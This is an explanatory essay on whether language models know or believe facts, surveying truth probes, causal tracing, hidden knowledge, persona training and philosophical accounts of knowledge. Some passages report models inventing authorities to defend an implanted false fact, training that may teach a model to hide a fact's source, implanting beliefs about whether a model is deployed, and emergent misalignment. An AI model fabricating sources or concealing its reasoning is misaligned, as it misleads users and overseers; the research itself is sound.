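Smolin and Wilder estimated a hidden number, *z*, from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, depending on the subject area. Weaker models were much less predictable. Adding a second hidden number made no detectable difference, so for these judgements it seems reasonable to say that a capable model has one degree of belief, which some prompts measure better than others.

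The same may not hold for edited facts, where different tests often disagree. After RLEdit's edits, for example, Llama-3-8B often wrote a new answer but didn't choose it from a list. The gravity model used its false law but also rejected it. These results might reflect one property measured by tests of varying difficulty, or several properties that share a name.

Data on individual facts could separate these possibilities, though averages can't. Suppose 80% of edits pass a paraphrase test and 50% pass a test of consequences. If both tests measure one thing and the second is simply harder, nearly every edit that passes the second should also pass the first, so about 50% should pass both. If the tests measure unrelated things, only about 40% should pass both. If results near 40% recurred across many pairs of tests, we would need to specify which ability we mean when we ask whether an edited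 model knows its new fact.

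## Looking inside the model

Researchers can record every number a language model computes on the way to an answer, change some of them and run the model again. This gives them evidence that more questions can't provide, because a believer and an actor who never breaks character give the same answers. If a model that believes the Eiffel Tower is in Rome differs from one that only plays along, the difference may well show up in these numbers, though it is hard to know what to look for.

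### How to train and read a truth probe

Much of this work uses truth probes, the simple classifiers that Slocum and colleagues applied to implanted facts. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained their probes in much the same way, on 800 true and 800 false statements. They tried different layers and kept the ones where the probe also worked on statements outside its training set.

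To read the probe, a researcher runs a new statement through the model and computes *s*, the weighted sum of its activity that tends to be high for true statements and low for false ones. The raw sum has no natural zero, and putting the statement into a chat format shifts it, so Sturgeon and colleagues rescaled it:

calibrated score = (*s* − *F*) / (*T* − *F*),

where *F* and *T* are the average sums for known false and known true statements. A typical falsehood then scores 0 and a typical truth scores 1. Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5.

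Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare probing a model to working out from a brain scan whether someone believes the claim they are thinking about. The probe receives only the model's internal activity, not the words. It learns whatever best separates the true training statements from the false ones, which may not be truth itself. In earlier work, the two philosophers took a published probe that was over 80% accurate on common facts and tested it on negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even when its training included some other negated sentences.

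Probes can go wrong in other ways too. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that probes built to classify statements as true or false often assign one of those labels with high confidence to statements that are neither. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that a probe trained only on cases where the model follows its instructions can't distinguish the truth from the answer the instructions prescribe, which matters for anyone studying pretence.

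### Four standards for calling something a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for a model's internal states. The better a state meets them, the more useful it is to call that state a belief.

| Standard | What the internal state must do | Where behaviour comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Be mostly right about things the model should know | The model's success at its tasks is a main reason to expect true beliefs |
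| Coherence | Give rewordings the same reading and denials the opposite one | These are the paraphrase and negation tests, applied to activity |
| Uniformity | Work the same way across subjects | Not directly |
| Use | Help to determine what the model writes | The evidence is a change in the answer |

The accuracy requirement applies to the state as a whole, so a model can meet it and still have a false belief about the Eiffel Tower. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, since a developer could train a model on lies, but they thought reasonableness was too hard to test. Accuracy is a problematic requirement because other properties coincide with truth on any usable set of statements. For example, nearly every true statement in such a set is also easy to verify online.

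A researcher can test coherence without knowing the right answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model that is confident it's even should be equally confident that it isn't odd. However, coherence isn't enough to identify belief, because judgments about what most Westerners believe may be about as coherent as judgments about what is true.

The evidence on uniformity is mixed. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on one task generally fail on others and rely on almost entirely different parts of the model's internal activity. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) argues that the internal separation of true from false depends on how closely a statement resembles the model's training text. By contrast, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct represents truth consistently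 in affirmed and negated statements, but that probes failed to generalise on any of six topics in a much smaller and older Llama. Uniformity may therefore improve as models do. It's the least convincing of the four as a condition on knowing. Herrmann and Levinstein call it pragmatic because it makes beliefs easier for researchers to find. A model could represent truth about cities in one way and about arithmetic in another, and still know plenty about both.

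They use a hypothetical experiment to illustrate what it means for a model to use a representation. A model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. The researcher shifts its internal representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and asks again. If the model now recommends a newspaper, the original representation was probably guiding its advice. This is much better evidence than a probe's accuracy because it shows that the model uses the information. But the test only works if we know the model's goal. True beliefs help both honest and deceptive models, which write different things, so Chisholm and Geach's objection applies here too.

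Herrmann and Levinstein's practical reason for looking inside a model was that its behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs. They wrote in 2024 that the usual method of offering people bets wouldn't work on a model because it can't spend money. But Smolin and Wilder described bets to models, and for the most capable ones, the degree of belief they inferred from other answers predicted decisions well, even when the choice was framed in a way they had left out when fitting their formula. So models' behaviour seems to reveal more about their beliefs now than it did in 2024.

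### Tracing a fact through the network

A probe can show that information is present somewhere without showing that the answer came from it. Causal tracing tests the second point directly. Meng and colleagues used it to decide which layer ROME should edit:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record its internal activity. It predicts "Seattle".
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer. It usually loses the answer.
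3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one token in one layer put back the vector from the clean run, then let the computation continue.
4. Compare the probability of "Seattle" in the two noisy runs.

The difference is the indirect effect of the restored vector:

indirect effect = P(Seattle | noise, one vector restored) − P(Seattle | noise).

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at the subject's last token, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, the MLPs' contribution peaked at 6.6 points, while attention's was only 1.6. Meng and colleagues inferred that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject. They built ROME partly to test this, and took the success of its edits as confirmation.

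Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether the two kinds of evidence agree fact by fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J could complete correctly. For many of these, tracing found the largest effect outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT edit GPT-J. They then edited each fact at nine layers and measured success as the increase in the new object's probability, divided by the largest increase possible.

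If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best there. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

ROME achieved 99% of the possible rise at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was very little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with paraphrase and neighbourhood scores, and when they erased or strengthened facts instead of replacing them. Even when they designed the edit to resemble tracing, by making the model give the right answer despite the noise, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation.

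The high success rate at nearly every layer is a bigger problem for the original argument than the missing correlation. Editing a layer could change the model's output even if the fact is stored elsewhere, so an edit that works at layer 6 doesn't show that layer 6 held the fact when the same edit also works at layers 1, 13 and 25. Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had conjectured something like this for the middle layers, but the edits worked far outside them.

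Later results still don't support the inference. *KnowledgeDebugger* traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how the prompt was worded. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites follow-up work that reached the same conclusion as Hase and colleagues on other models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compared tracing with editing success across layers in two models that fill in text in any order, and found a correlation of 0.98 for one and 0.33 for the other.

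This removes one reason for locating knowledge of a fact in the middle layers and only the saying of it in late attention. ROME's success shows that a middle layer can pass a new fact to the rest of the network in a usable form. The knowledge may have been somewhere else before the edit, or spread over many layers. Tracing may well still show which parts of the network carry a fact during ordinary recall, but that is a different question from where an edit can override it.

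### Answers that a model never gives

Kate believed she was guessing, but she still wrote the right answer, "1603". In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for a more extreme case, in which a model never gives the right answer but its internal activity still singles that answer out.

They define knowledge relative to a method of scoring answers. Take every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer to a question, and let *S* be the score. Then

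K = (pairs where S(correct) > S(incorrect)) / (all pairs).

The score can be external, such as the probability that the model outputs the answer or the probability that it outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is right. It can also be internal, computed by a probe from the model's activity as it processes the question and answer together. A model has hidden knowledge if K is clearly higher with the internal score than with any external one.

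Gekhman and colleagues asked three models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it hadn't come up. They trained the probe on separate questions, mostly ones the model answered correctly, so that it could learn what the activity looks like when the model has the fact. The probe gave a higher K than every external score for each model and type of question. The average relative increase was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above all the wrong ones even though the model hadn't produced it in 1,000 attempts.

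One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58. It's a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same number. These are Gemma's scores:

| Answer | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it true | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
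| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

By this definition Gemma knows the answer perfectly. Yet the probe gave the top-scoring answer, "Volvo Buses", only 0.465, which means more likely wrong than right. K doesn't reflect this because it only compares scores with one another. Ranking the right answer first is an achievement, but most people mean more than that by knowing something perfectly.

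A bias towards answers to which the model assigns high probability can't explain why the probe picked answers the model never gave, because it would count against them. The probe's training would encourage such a bias, since the correct examples were the model's own top answers.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) present a stronger challenge in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*. They asked the small model Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises, half with a valid conclusion and half with an altered one. It answered "YES" every time. Yet an internal probe separated valid from altered conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, even for forms of argument new to the probe, so the model seems to know which conclusions are valid even though its answers don't show it.

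Villuri and colleagues then compared how strongly the model favoured "YES" over "NO" just before it answered. It always favoured "YES", but more strongly when the conclusion was valid, and the strength of this preference alone separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.89. Shifting the cut-off between the two answers by one fixed amount raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. Most of the "hidden" verdict was therefore in the output probabilities, which can be read without a probe.

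Villuri and colleagues argue that this explains most of what earlier researchers called hidden knowledge. It doesn't explain Gekhman and colleagues' gap, because moving a cut-off leaves rankings unchanged and their probe ranked answers better than output probabilities did. But Villuri and colleagues also found that when models write their own answers, ten simple features of the answer's text can predict whether it's right as well as a probe can. Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question, which prevents a probe from succeeding just by recognising easy questions, but their probe could still have picked up on wording.

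In other studies, a probe can score well partly by detecting which questions are easy. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. Probes that read a different model's activity did about as well as those that read the model's own, since the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions. On questions where the models differed, probes that read the model's own activity did modestly better for facts and no better for mathematics. So a model seems to carry some information about what it can recall that other models lack, but much less than a probe's raw accuracy suggests.

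Even if all of Gekhman and colleagues' hidden answers are real, it's unclear whether the model itself knows them. A doctor can find an infection in a patient's blood without the patient knowing about it. The probe learned to read Gemma's activity from labelled examples, while Gemma kept writing "BMW". By Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use, an internal ranking that never affects what the model does isn't a belief.

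The "calling it true" column suggests a middle position. In every setting, K was higher when measured by asking the model to judge an answer than by the probability of the model writing it. Similarly, a person with a name on the tip of their tongue can recognise it when someone else says it. So knowing probably doesn't require producing the answer, but it's harder to make sense of knowledge that no question, hint or list of options would ever bring out.

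### Playing Darwin

Most edited facts are false, so the more pressing question is whether a model that asserts a falsehood also represents it as true. Sturgeon and colleagues studied this with 15 personas, including Charles Darwin. For each persona, they wrote false statements that the persona would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and false statements on similar topics that the persona would have rejected.

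A detailed prompt made Llama 3.3 70B identify itself as the persona every time, but hardly changed what the probe classified as true. The researchers also trained models in three ways. The first was ordinary fine-tuning on 300 answers in character. The second, Open Character Training, teaches the model a written account of the character's outlook and voice, then trains it on descriptions of itself as that character. The third used bad medical advice to produce emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model malicious in general.

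| Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in calibrated probe score | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

For ordinary role-play, the probe and the behaviour point to the same conclusion. The fine-tuned model talked like Darwin but usually backed down when told "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." It didn't give in to every challenge, since it defended statements that were both true and accepted in the persona's day 64.9% of the time. A researcher could have found the pretence by asking follow-up questions, without looking inside the model.

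The lower two rows are more interesting because the models behave similarly but their probe scores differ. The scores seem to distinguish a model that is deep in character from one whose picture of the world has shifted, although the rows involve different falsehoods. The persona models had to defend outdated beliefs, whereas the rise of 0.28 is for claims such as denials of historical atrocities. Both kinds of training also changed the direction in the model's activity that corresponds to truth, so Sturgeon and colleagues had to train a new probe for each model.

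The probe may be measuring something other than belief. After fine-tuning, the outdated beliefs scored 0.43 on average, and only 0.05 of that came from the training. They must therefore have scored nearly 0.4 in a model that wasn't playing a character, which suggests that the probe responds partly to how plausible a statement sounds. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that it may track coherence or likelihood. They use "belief" as shorthand for the combination of the probe's reading and the model's behaviour, but the two are only loosely connected. The model had about a 7% chance of defending a statement that scored one standard deviation below the probe's average, compared with 27% for a statement one standard deviation above it.

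### Believing as behaving

When Sutradhar and Roger say a model believes a fact, they "mean that it behaves as if it does", a definition that leaves out internal states. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, putting each document's fact in a marked part of the prompt, so that the model would learn to accept whatever fact appeared there.

The belief rate here is the share of responses that act on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source. The rate on simple questions about facts that weren't in the training data rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

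Some of that rise comes from a change in what the model says about its sources. When the original model went along with a fact in the prompt, it almost always said where the fact came from. But a traveller who says "According to my guidebook, the tower is in Rome" may believe it completely. After the same kind of training, a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on about 90% of the facts, but at most 20% of the time without citing the prompt. Whether it believed nearly all of the facts or few of them depends on whether citing a source counts against belief.

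Sutradhar and Roger also looked inside, because they doubted that behaviour alone could distinguish believing a fact from following it. They used a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates activity in the middle of the network into the words it pushes the model towards. At each token they took the top ten words and counted those to do with falsity, such as "wrong" and "mistaken", along with their Chinese equivalents. The idea is that a model repeating something it considers false tends to have such words in its activity even if it never writes them. These are the average counts just after the model had read the fact:

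| Model | Fact in the prompt | Falsity words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Trained on documents about one false fact | That fact | 0.006 |
| Trained on documents about one false fact | A different false fact | 0.324 |
| Trained to accept facts in the prompt | False | 0.013 |
| Trained to accept facts in the prompt | True | 0.010 |

The last two rows are good evidence against the idea that the model silently marks the fact as false, and the result also held when Sutradhar and Roger fitted a separate lens to each trained model. But training also lowered the count for ordinary false statements put in the prompt without the special marking, from 1.74 in the original model to about 0.3 in the trained ones. A low count could therefore mean that the model believes the fact, or that it has become worse at noticing falsehoods in its prompt. The count also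 didn't predict which facts this model would keep when a user pushed back (the correlation was 0.03).

They then trained the model further, rewarding it for acting on the fact and never mentioning the prompt. The belief rate rose again, but they warn that this training makes the rate harder to trust, because the model may have learned to hide the source without believing the fact any more strongly. Elazar and colleagues' training for consistency raised the same problem. The falsity count is a useful check partly because nobody had trained the model to lower it.

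Sutradhar and Roger don't fully keep to their definition. For facts about the model's own situation, such as whether it is in a real deployment, they measured only changes in behaviour and declined to claim that the model believed them, because it might be going along with what it was told. That worry would make no sense if believing only meant behaving as if one believed. Their definition seems to work as a label for a measurement, and they still treat belief as something the measurement can miss.

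### What an internal test depends on

Researchers need behaviour to set up or check these internal measures. Gekhman and colleagues assumed that a model knew a fact if it gave the right answer, and trained their probe on those cases. Sutradhar and Roger compared their falsity counts with how firmly models held on to facts. If a probe classified the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome as false, but the model booked flights to Rome to see it, corrected maps that put it in Paris and defended the claim in arguments, most people would suspect that the probe was wrong.

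Behaviour need not always be the final test of what a model knows. People first judged thermometers by whether they matched the feeling of hot and cold, but later trusted the readings over the feeling because the readings were more consistent with one another. A truth probe could earn the same trust by predicting what a model will do in new situations better than the model's past answers can. Differences as small as those between 7% and 27% are far from enough to earn it.

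An internal standard can also exclude systems that know things but work differently. Some Llama models have a single direction for truth. If we required every model to have one, a model that stored the truth about different subjects in different ways would fail, however well it used what it had learned. This would repeat the mistake of denying beliefs to Schwitzgebel's aliens, and Block's argument doesn't require such a strict standard.

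A probe's result can also reflect a by-product of training rather than disbelief, as may have happened when Slocum and colleagues' probe picked out implanted facts that the documents had presented as surprising. The best protection is to compare the false facts with true ones that were treated the same way. Sutradhar and Roger's counts of 0.013 and 0.010 are informative because both kinds of fact appeared in the same part of the prompt and went through the same trained model. An equivalent test for an edited fact would use the same method to insert a true fact that the model didn't already know, then check whether a probe can distinguish the two edits.

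## What generalisation leaves out: truth, justification and a believer

A model that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome doesn't know that the tower is there, because the tower is in Paris. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* reports that most epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) find it overwhelmingly plausible that nobody can know something false. People who say "I just knew we would lose" after their team has won mean only that they felt sure.

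This objection applies to nearly every experiment on editing. Hase and colleagues note that almost all evaluations measure how well a method turns a model's true answers into false ones. Testing corrections would be more useful, but it requires questions that models get wrong, and as models improve, those are increasingly questions that people find hard too. Because the edited statements are false, the standard results can show at most that a model believes them or has stored them in a usable form. Hase and colleagues suggest that one way to avoid the problem is to use real events from after the end of a model's training data.

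A change of government is an event of this kind. Keir Starmer replaced Rishi Sunak as British Prime Minister on 5 July 2024. Suppose a researcher replaces Sunak with Starmer in one copy of an older model on 3 July, as a deliberate falsehood, and makes the identical edit to another copy on 6 July, as a correction. The two copies have the same weights and get the same score on every test. The copy from 3 July was wrong and became right two days later, though nobody had changed it. Few people would say that it came to know who the Prime Minister was when Starmer took office. If they are right, good behaviour plus truth isn't enough for knowledge. And if the copy from 6 July does know, the difference must lie in its history, because the two copies have the same weights.

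### True by luck

Plato made a similar point about people. According to an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Socrates argues in the *Theaetetus* that true opinion isn't generally enough for knowledge. If a lawyer uses dishonest arguments to convince a jury of something that happens to be true, the jurors don't know it. The traditional remedy is to require justification as well, so that a true belief counts as knowledge if the believer has good grounds for it.

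Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, showed that a belief can be true and justified without being knowledge. In one of his cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His belief is true and he has good grounds for it, but he doesn't know it, because his grounds have nothing to do with what makes it true.

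Training on documents could produce a close parallel. Slocum and colleagues supported their false claim about traders and Fibonacci ratios with invented research. If economists later found that traders do favour those ratios, a model trained on the documents would have a true belief and could give detailed reasons for it, but all of those reasons would be made up.

Models also make up their own reasons. Sutradhar and Roger give examples in which a trained model had a single false fact in its prompt. While debugging code and giving advice, it invented authorities to support the fact and dismissed the true account as outdated. So when a model cites a source for an edited fact, it may have made up the source to fit the fact.

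*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) classes a model's success as lucky, and therefore not as knowledge in any robust sense, when the model acts correctly but explains its actions wrongly. That conclusion doesn't seem to follow. Plenty of cyclists would give a wrong explanation of how they keep their balance, but they don't stay upright by luck. A wrong explanation shows that the model can't report what produced its answer, but the process that produced it may still be reliable.

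### What the model would have said otherwise

Many philosophers responded to Gettier by looking at how a belief arises instead of what the believer can say in its defence. According to reliabilists, a true belief is knowledge if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, such as good eyesight. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the "generality problem" among the objections to this view. The process that produces any belief belongs to many types at once, and some of those types may be reliable while others aren't.

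The problem is acute for editing because the same arithmetic inside the network can count as reliable or unreliable, depending on how we describe the process. If we describe it as "using ROME on a sentence", its reliability can't exceed the share of true sentences that researchers supply, which is zero for CounterFact. It may be very reliable if we describe it as "a newsroom using ROME on confirmed election results".

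Robert Nozick, in his 1981 book *Philosophical Explanations*, asked instead what the person would believe if things were different. On his account, a person S knows a statement P if P is true, S believes it, and two further conditions hold:

- if P were false, S wouldn't believe it;
- if P were still true but circumstances were slightly different, S would still believe it.

Both conditions assume that S uses the same method to form the belief. Someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock doesn't know the time, because they would have believed the same thing an hour later.

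Whether an edited model meets Nozick's condition depends on the editor, because the condition concerns what the model would have believed if Starmer hadn't become Prime Minister. An editor who follows the official results would have left Sunak's name in place, while a researcher who picks names at random might well have installed Starmer's anyway. The same procedure could have installed Charles Darwin's name just as easily, which makes an edit look rather like a stopped clock. But that doesn't mean the edit fails the condition, just as a printing press's ability to print any name doesn't count against a careful newspaper.

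This explains the difference between the two copies from July 2024. If Starmer's party had lost the election, nobody would have made the correction on 6 July, but the copy from 3 July would still have named Starmer. The copies have the same contents and differ only in what they would have contained in that case, so no behavioural test or probe could tell them apart.

Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, distinguishes correction that a model inherits from correction that continues to operate. People check and correct one another's writing, and a model trained on that writing can inherit some of the benefit. After training, though, new changes in the world can't affect the output of a model that has only text to go on. If Starmer had resigned a week after the edit, the edited model would have kept naming him, as would an unedited model that had learned his name in training.

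It would be too strict to say that neither model ever knew. A sailor who has been at sea without news for a month can still know who the Prime Minister is, because the office seldom changes hands that quickly. After five years the sailor would be guessing, even if the guess was right. By this standard, a model's knowledge of who holds an office would expire within a few years, while its knowledge of where the Eiffel Tower is would last much longer.

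Nozick's account has problems too. Wolff (1998) notes in an encyclopedia entry on Nozick's *Philosophical Explanations* that the account allows someone to know "P and Q" without knowing Q, which many critics consider absurd. Failing Nozick's condition is therefore a good reason to doubt that a model knows something, but it doesn't prove that the model lacks that knowledge.

### The editor as informant

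People also depend on others for facts like this. Hardly anyone saw Starmer take office; most people read or heard about it, and would have believed a different name if their source had given one. We still say they know, if the source was reliable. Someone who thinks edited models can know things could say that the editor is the model's informant. This is a good reply to the complaint that an edit could have installed any name, because the same complaint applies to a trusting pupil.

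A pupil normally contributes something, however. Some philosophers think that a hearer needs positive reasons to trust a speaker, and others that a hearer may trust anyone they have no reason to doubt. Even on the more generous view, the hearer should be able to notice signs that a speaker is lying or confused. A ROME edit comes with no speaker to assess, and the model has no opportunity to reject it. We could measure how much the learner contributes as

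selectivity = P(accepts | the statement is true) − P(accepts | the statement is false).

ROME installed false statements in GPT-2 XL 100% of the time by CounterFact's measure of efficacy, so its selectivity there can't be above zero. Hase and colleagues cite earlier work in which falsehoods were easier to install than corrections. That would make selectivity negative, though probably because models tend to make mistakes on harder facts, not because falsehoods are inherently easier to install.

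Training on documents gives a model more information for judging a claim. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to attribute the claims to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody in particular. The attribution made no difference to how far the model accepted the claims. In another experiment, they trained models on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post explaining how researchers use synthetic documents to implant beliefs. Synthetic documents implanted beliefs just as well afterwards. When asked about documents labelled as fake, models easily recognised them as false, but training on those documents still implanted the more plausible claims. So the models could judge a source but made little use of this ability when learning from it.

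In other experiments, models discriminated more between reliable and unreliable sources. In *Taken out of context* (2023), researchers trained models on descriptions of chatbots from two sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, which contradicted each other. The training data also included descriptions with no source, and between 50% and 100% of these, depending on the run, agreed with TechNews. The models learned to give the more reliable source's answer. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) found something similar in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. Hase and colleagues summarise that finding as models sometimes relying more during training on the kind of data that helps them predict later data.

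These findings may be compatible. TechNews had a track record in the training data, whereas Slocum and colleagues changed only the names and credentials in their documents. Perhaps models can learn to trust a source from its track record but not from its name or credentials. That would be a reasonable way to learn from others, but a single edit gives a model no track record to learn from.

It remains unclear whether an editor's reliability can count as the model's own. If a surgeon rewired patients' brains so that they woke up with true beliefs about politics, the surgeon might be very reliable, but it would be odd to praise the patients for being well informed. Reynolds attributes the capacity for correction to an "arrangement", which is a model together with whatever records, tools and reviewers are working with it on a task. A newsroom that edits its model after every election would be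 part of one. Reynolds also warns against drawing the boundary too widely, since every model would then get credit for the whole of human science. So we can say that the newsroom and its model together keep track of who governs Britain. The model alone only contains one result of the newsroom's work, much as a printed page would.

### Five definitions and a survey

Fierro and colleagues worked out how to test a language model against five philosophical definitions of knowledge, two of which are the strict and looser versions of closure. They also surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, on how far they agreed with each definition on a scale from 1 to 5. In the table, "agree" means 4 or 5 and "disagree" means 1 or 2:

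| A model knows P if | How to test it | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| P is true, and it believes P and all that follows from P | Measure its confidence in P, its consequences and anything that conflicts with it | 49% disagree | 52% agree |
| P is true, and it believes P with justification | Trace the belief to training text that states P, or to sound reasoning | 47% agree, 34% disagree | 57% agree |
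| P is in its store of knowledge | Find the store | 84% disagree | 57% disagree |
| P is true, and it believes P purely because it aims at truth | Trace the belief to reliable data, and show that the model can tell reliable data from unreliable | 62% agree | 57% agree |
| P is true, and believing P leads it to correct and relevant predictions | Check a sample of relevant consequences | 60% disagree | 36% disagree, 31% agree |

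(Fierro and colleagues credit the definition with justification to Nozick and say that Gettier challenged him. But Gettier was writing in 1963 against definitions by Roderick Chisholm and A. J. Ayer, and Nozick later offered his own conditions in place of justification.)

Edited facts do worst on the most popular definition of knowledge, which requires the model to believe P purely because it aims at truth. ROME searches for a value that makes the model write the new object, whether or not that object is correct. But ordinary training also rewards a model equally for predicting the next word of a falsehood or a truth. The same objection therefore casts doubt on most of what models learn from text, unless later training for truthfulness changes how they use it.

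Using the definition that requires justification, Fierro and colleagues concluded that Llama-3 was justified because they judged its step-by-step explanation of why platypuses are mammals to be correct. A correct explanation is better than an invented authority, but the model might have given the same answer for some other reason. The definition that requires a store of knowledge depends on something nobody had identified in a language model. If the store is everything a model says, the definition is useless because it makes saying something the same as knowing it.

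The prediction-based definition is closest to what researchers do when they test ripple effects, but most of the philosophers rejected it. Fierro and colleagues suspect that the word "useful" in their survey misled people into thinking all knowledge must serve some purpose.

They also asked whether language models know things:

| Question | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Do they have knowledge now? | 11% yes, 54% no | 34% yes, 31% no |
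| Can they have it in theory? | 24% yes, 33% no | 55% yes, 21% no |

Most of the others were undecided or found the question unclear. There were only about 38 computer scientists, so the gap between 34% and 31% is roughly one person. All the respondents were volunteers recruited through mailing lists and personal contacts, and their answers about "now" concern the models of 2024. The split between the professions is probably real, though, and it isn't just a prejudice in favour of humans, since only 22% of the philosophers denied that non-human entities can know things.

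Fierro and colleagues' complaint that editing papers use two standards looks more serious if knowledge requires truth. The standard for the edited model is stricter about behaviour, because it also tests rewordings, but it no longer requires the answer to be true. A researcher who says that a model used to know the Eiffel Tower was in Paris, and now knows it's in Rome, is using "know" in two senses.

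### Who the believer is

Nearly all of these definitions assume that there is a believer. Suppose an edited model names Starmer when a user asks who the Prime Minister is, but names Sunak when it continues a blog post. Hase and colleagues describe three ways of thinking about language models, and each explains these two answers differently.

If the model is a single agent with one set of beliefs, it has contradicted itself, and the edit hasn't fully changed its mind.

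The model might instead be a simulator of many speakers. It learned from text by many authors who disagreed with one another, and on this view it represents their beliefs and has none of its own. The edit may have changed what the simulated assistant believes without affecting the simulated blogger. That needn't be a fault, because real bloggers are often wrong or out of date. The simulator would be worse if every character named Starmer as prime minister, including one who had been in a coma since 2023.

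If the model is more like a database, it has two conflicting entries. A database doesn't aim to be consistent, so the people who built it are responsible for the conflict. A database wouldn't know who the Prime Minister was even if all its entries agreed.

A failure to generalise is therefore evidence that a model lacks knowledge only if the model is something like a single agent. Hase and colleagues note that training with human feedback pushes models in this direction, because it rewards answers that are truthful and don't contradict one another. Nobody knows how far it pushes them. When an edit fails to generalise, researchers can't easily tell whether the editing method was poor, the model is bad at keeping its beliefs consistent, or the model was imitating its training text.

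Slocum and colleagues' experiments provide some evidence on both sides. They suggest that training a model to pretend a claim is true doesn't implant the belief, because it changes a part of the model that handles role-play and leaves its usual truthful character alone, as we would expect from a simulator. But training on documents by thousands of imaginary authors did change what the assistant said in its own voice, so its beliefs aren't isolated from those of the other speakers.

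The believer could also be a single run of the model rather than the model itself. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about uncertain cases, such as which player in a game was secretly the werewolf. For each case, they collected several pieces of reasoning and had the model state a probability several times after each one. About half of the variation in its answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before them. But answers from one run still helped predict decisions in another, so the runs had a good deal in common.

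An edit changes the weights, which all runs share, but any run can still reason its way to rejecting the new fact. Qwen3-32B did this when it decided that a marriage was fictional. It may then be more accurate to say that some runs believe the fact and others don't. This should matter less for well-known facts than for the guesswork that Smolin and Wilder studied.

### Knowledge as a technical term

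Researchers can avoid these questions by saying that "knowledge" is a technical term. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, define it much as Petroni and colleagues did. A model "masters" a piece of knowledge if it fills the gap in a sentence with any answer on a list of acceptable ones, such as "Biden" or "Joe Biden". Physicists similarly redefine "work" so that someone who stands still holding a heavy suitcase does no work on it, and nobody concludes that holding the suitcase isn't tiring.

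This position is reasonable because an agreed definition lets researchers compare editing methods, and the results on rewordings and ripple effects are just as informative whether or not models know anything. In Fierro and colleagues' survey, 44% of computer scientists and 33% of philosophers thought knowledge should be defined differently for non-humans.

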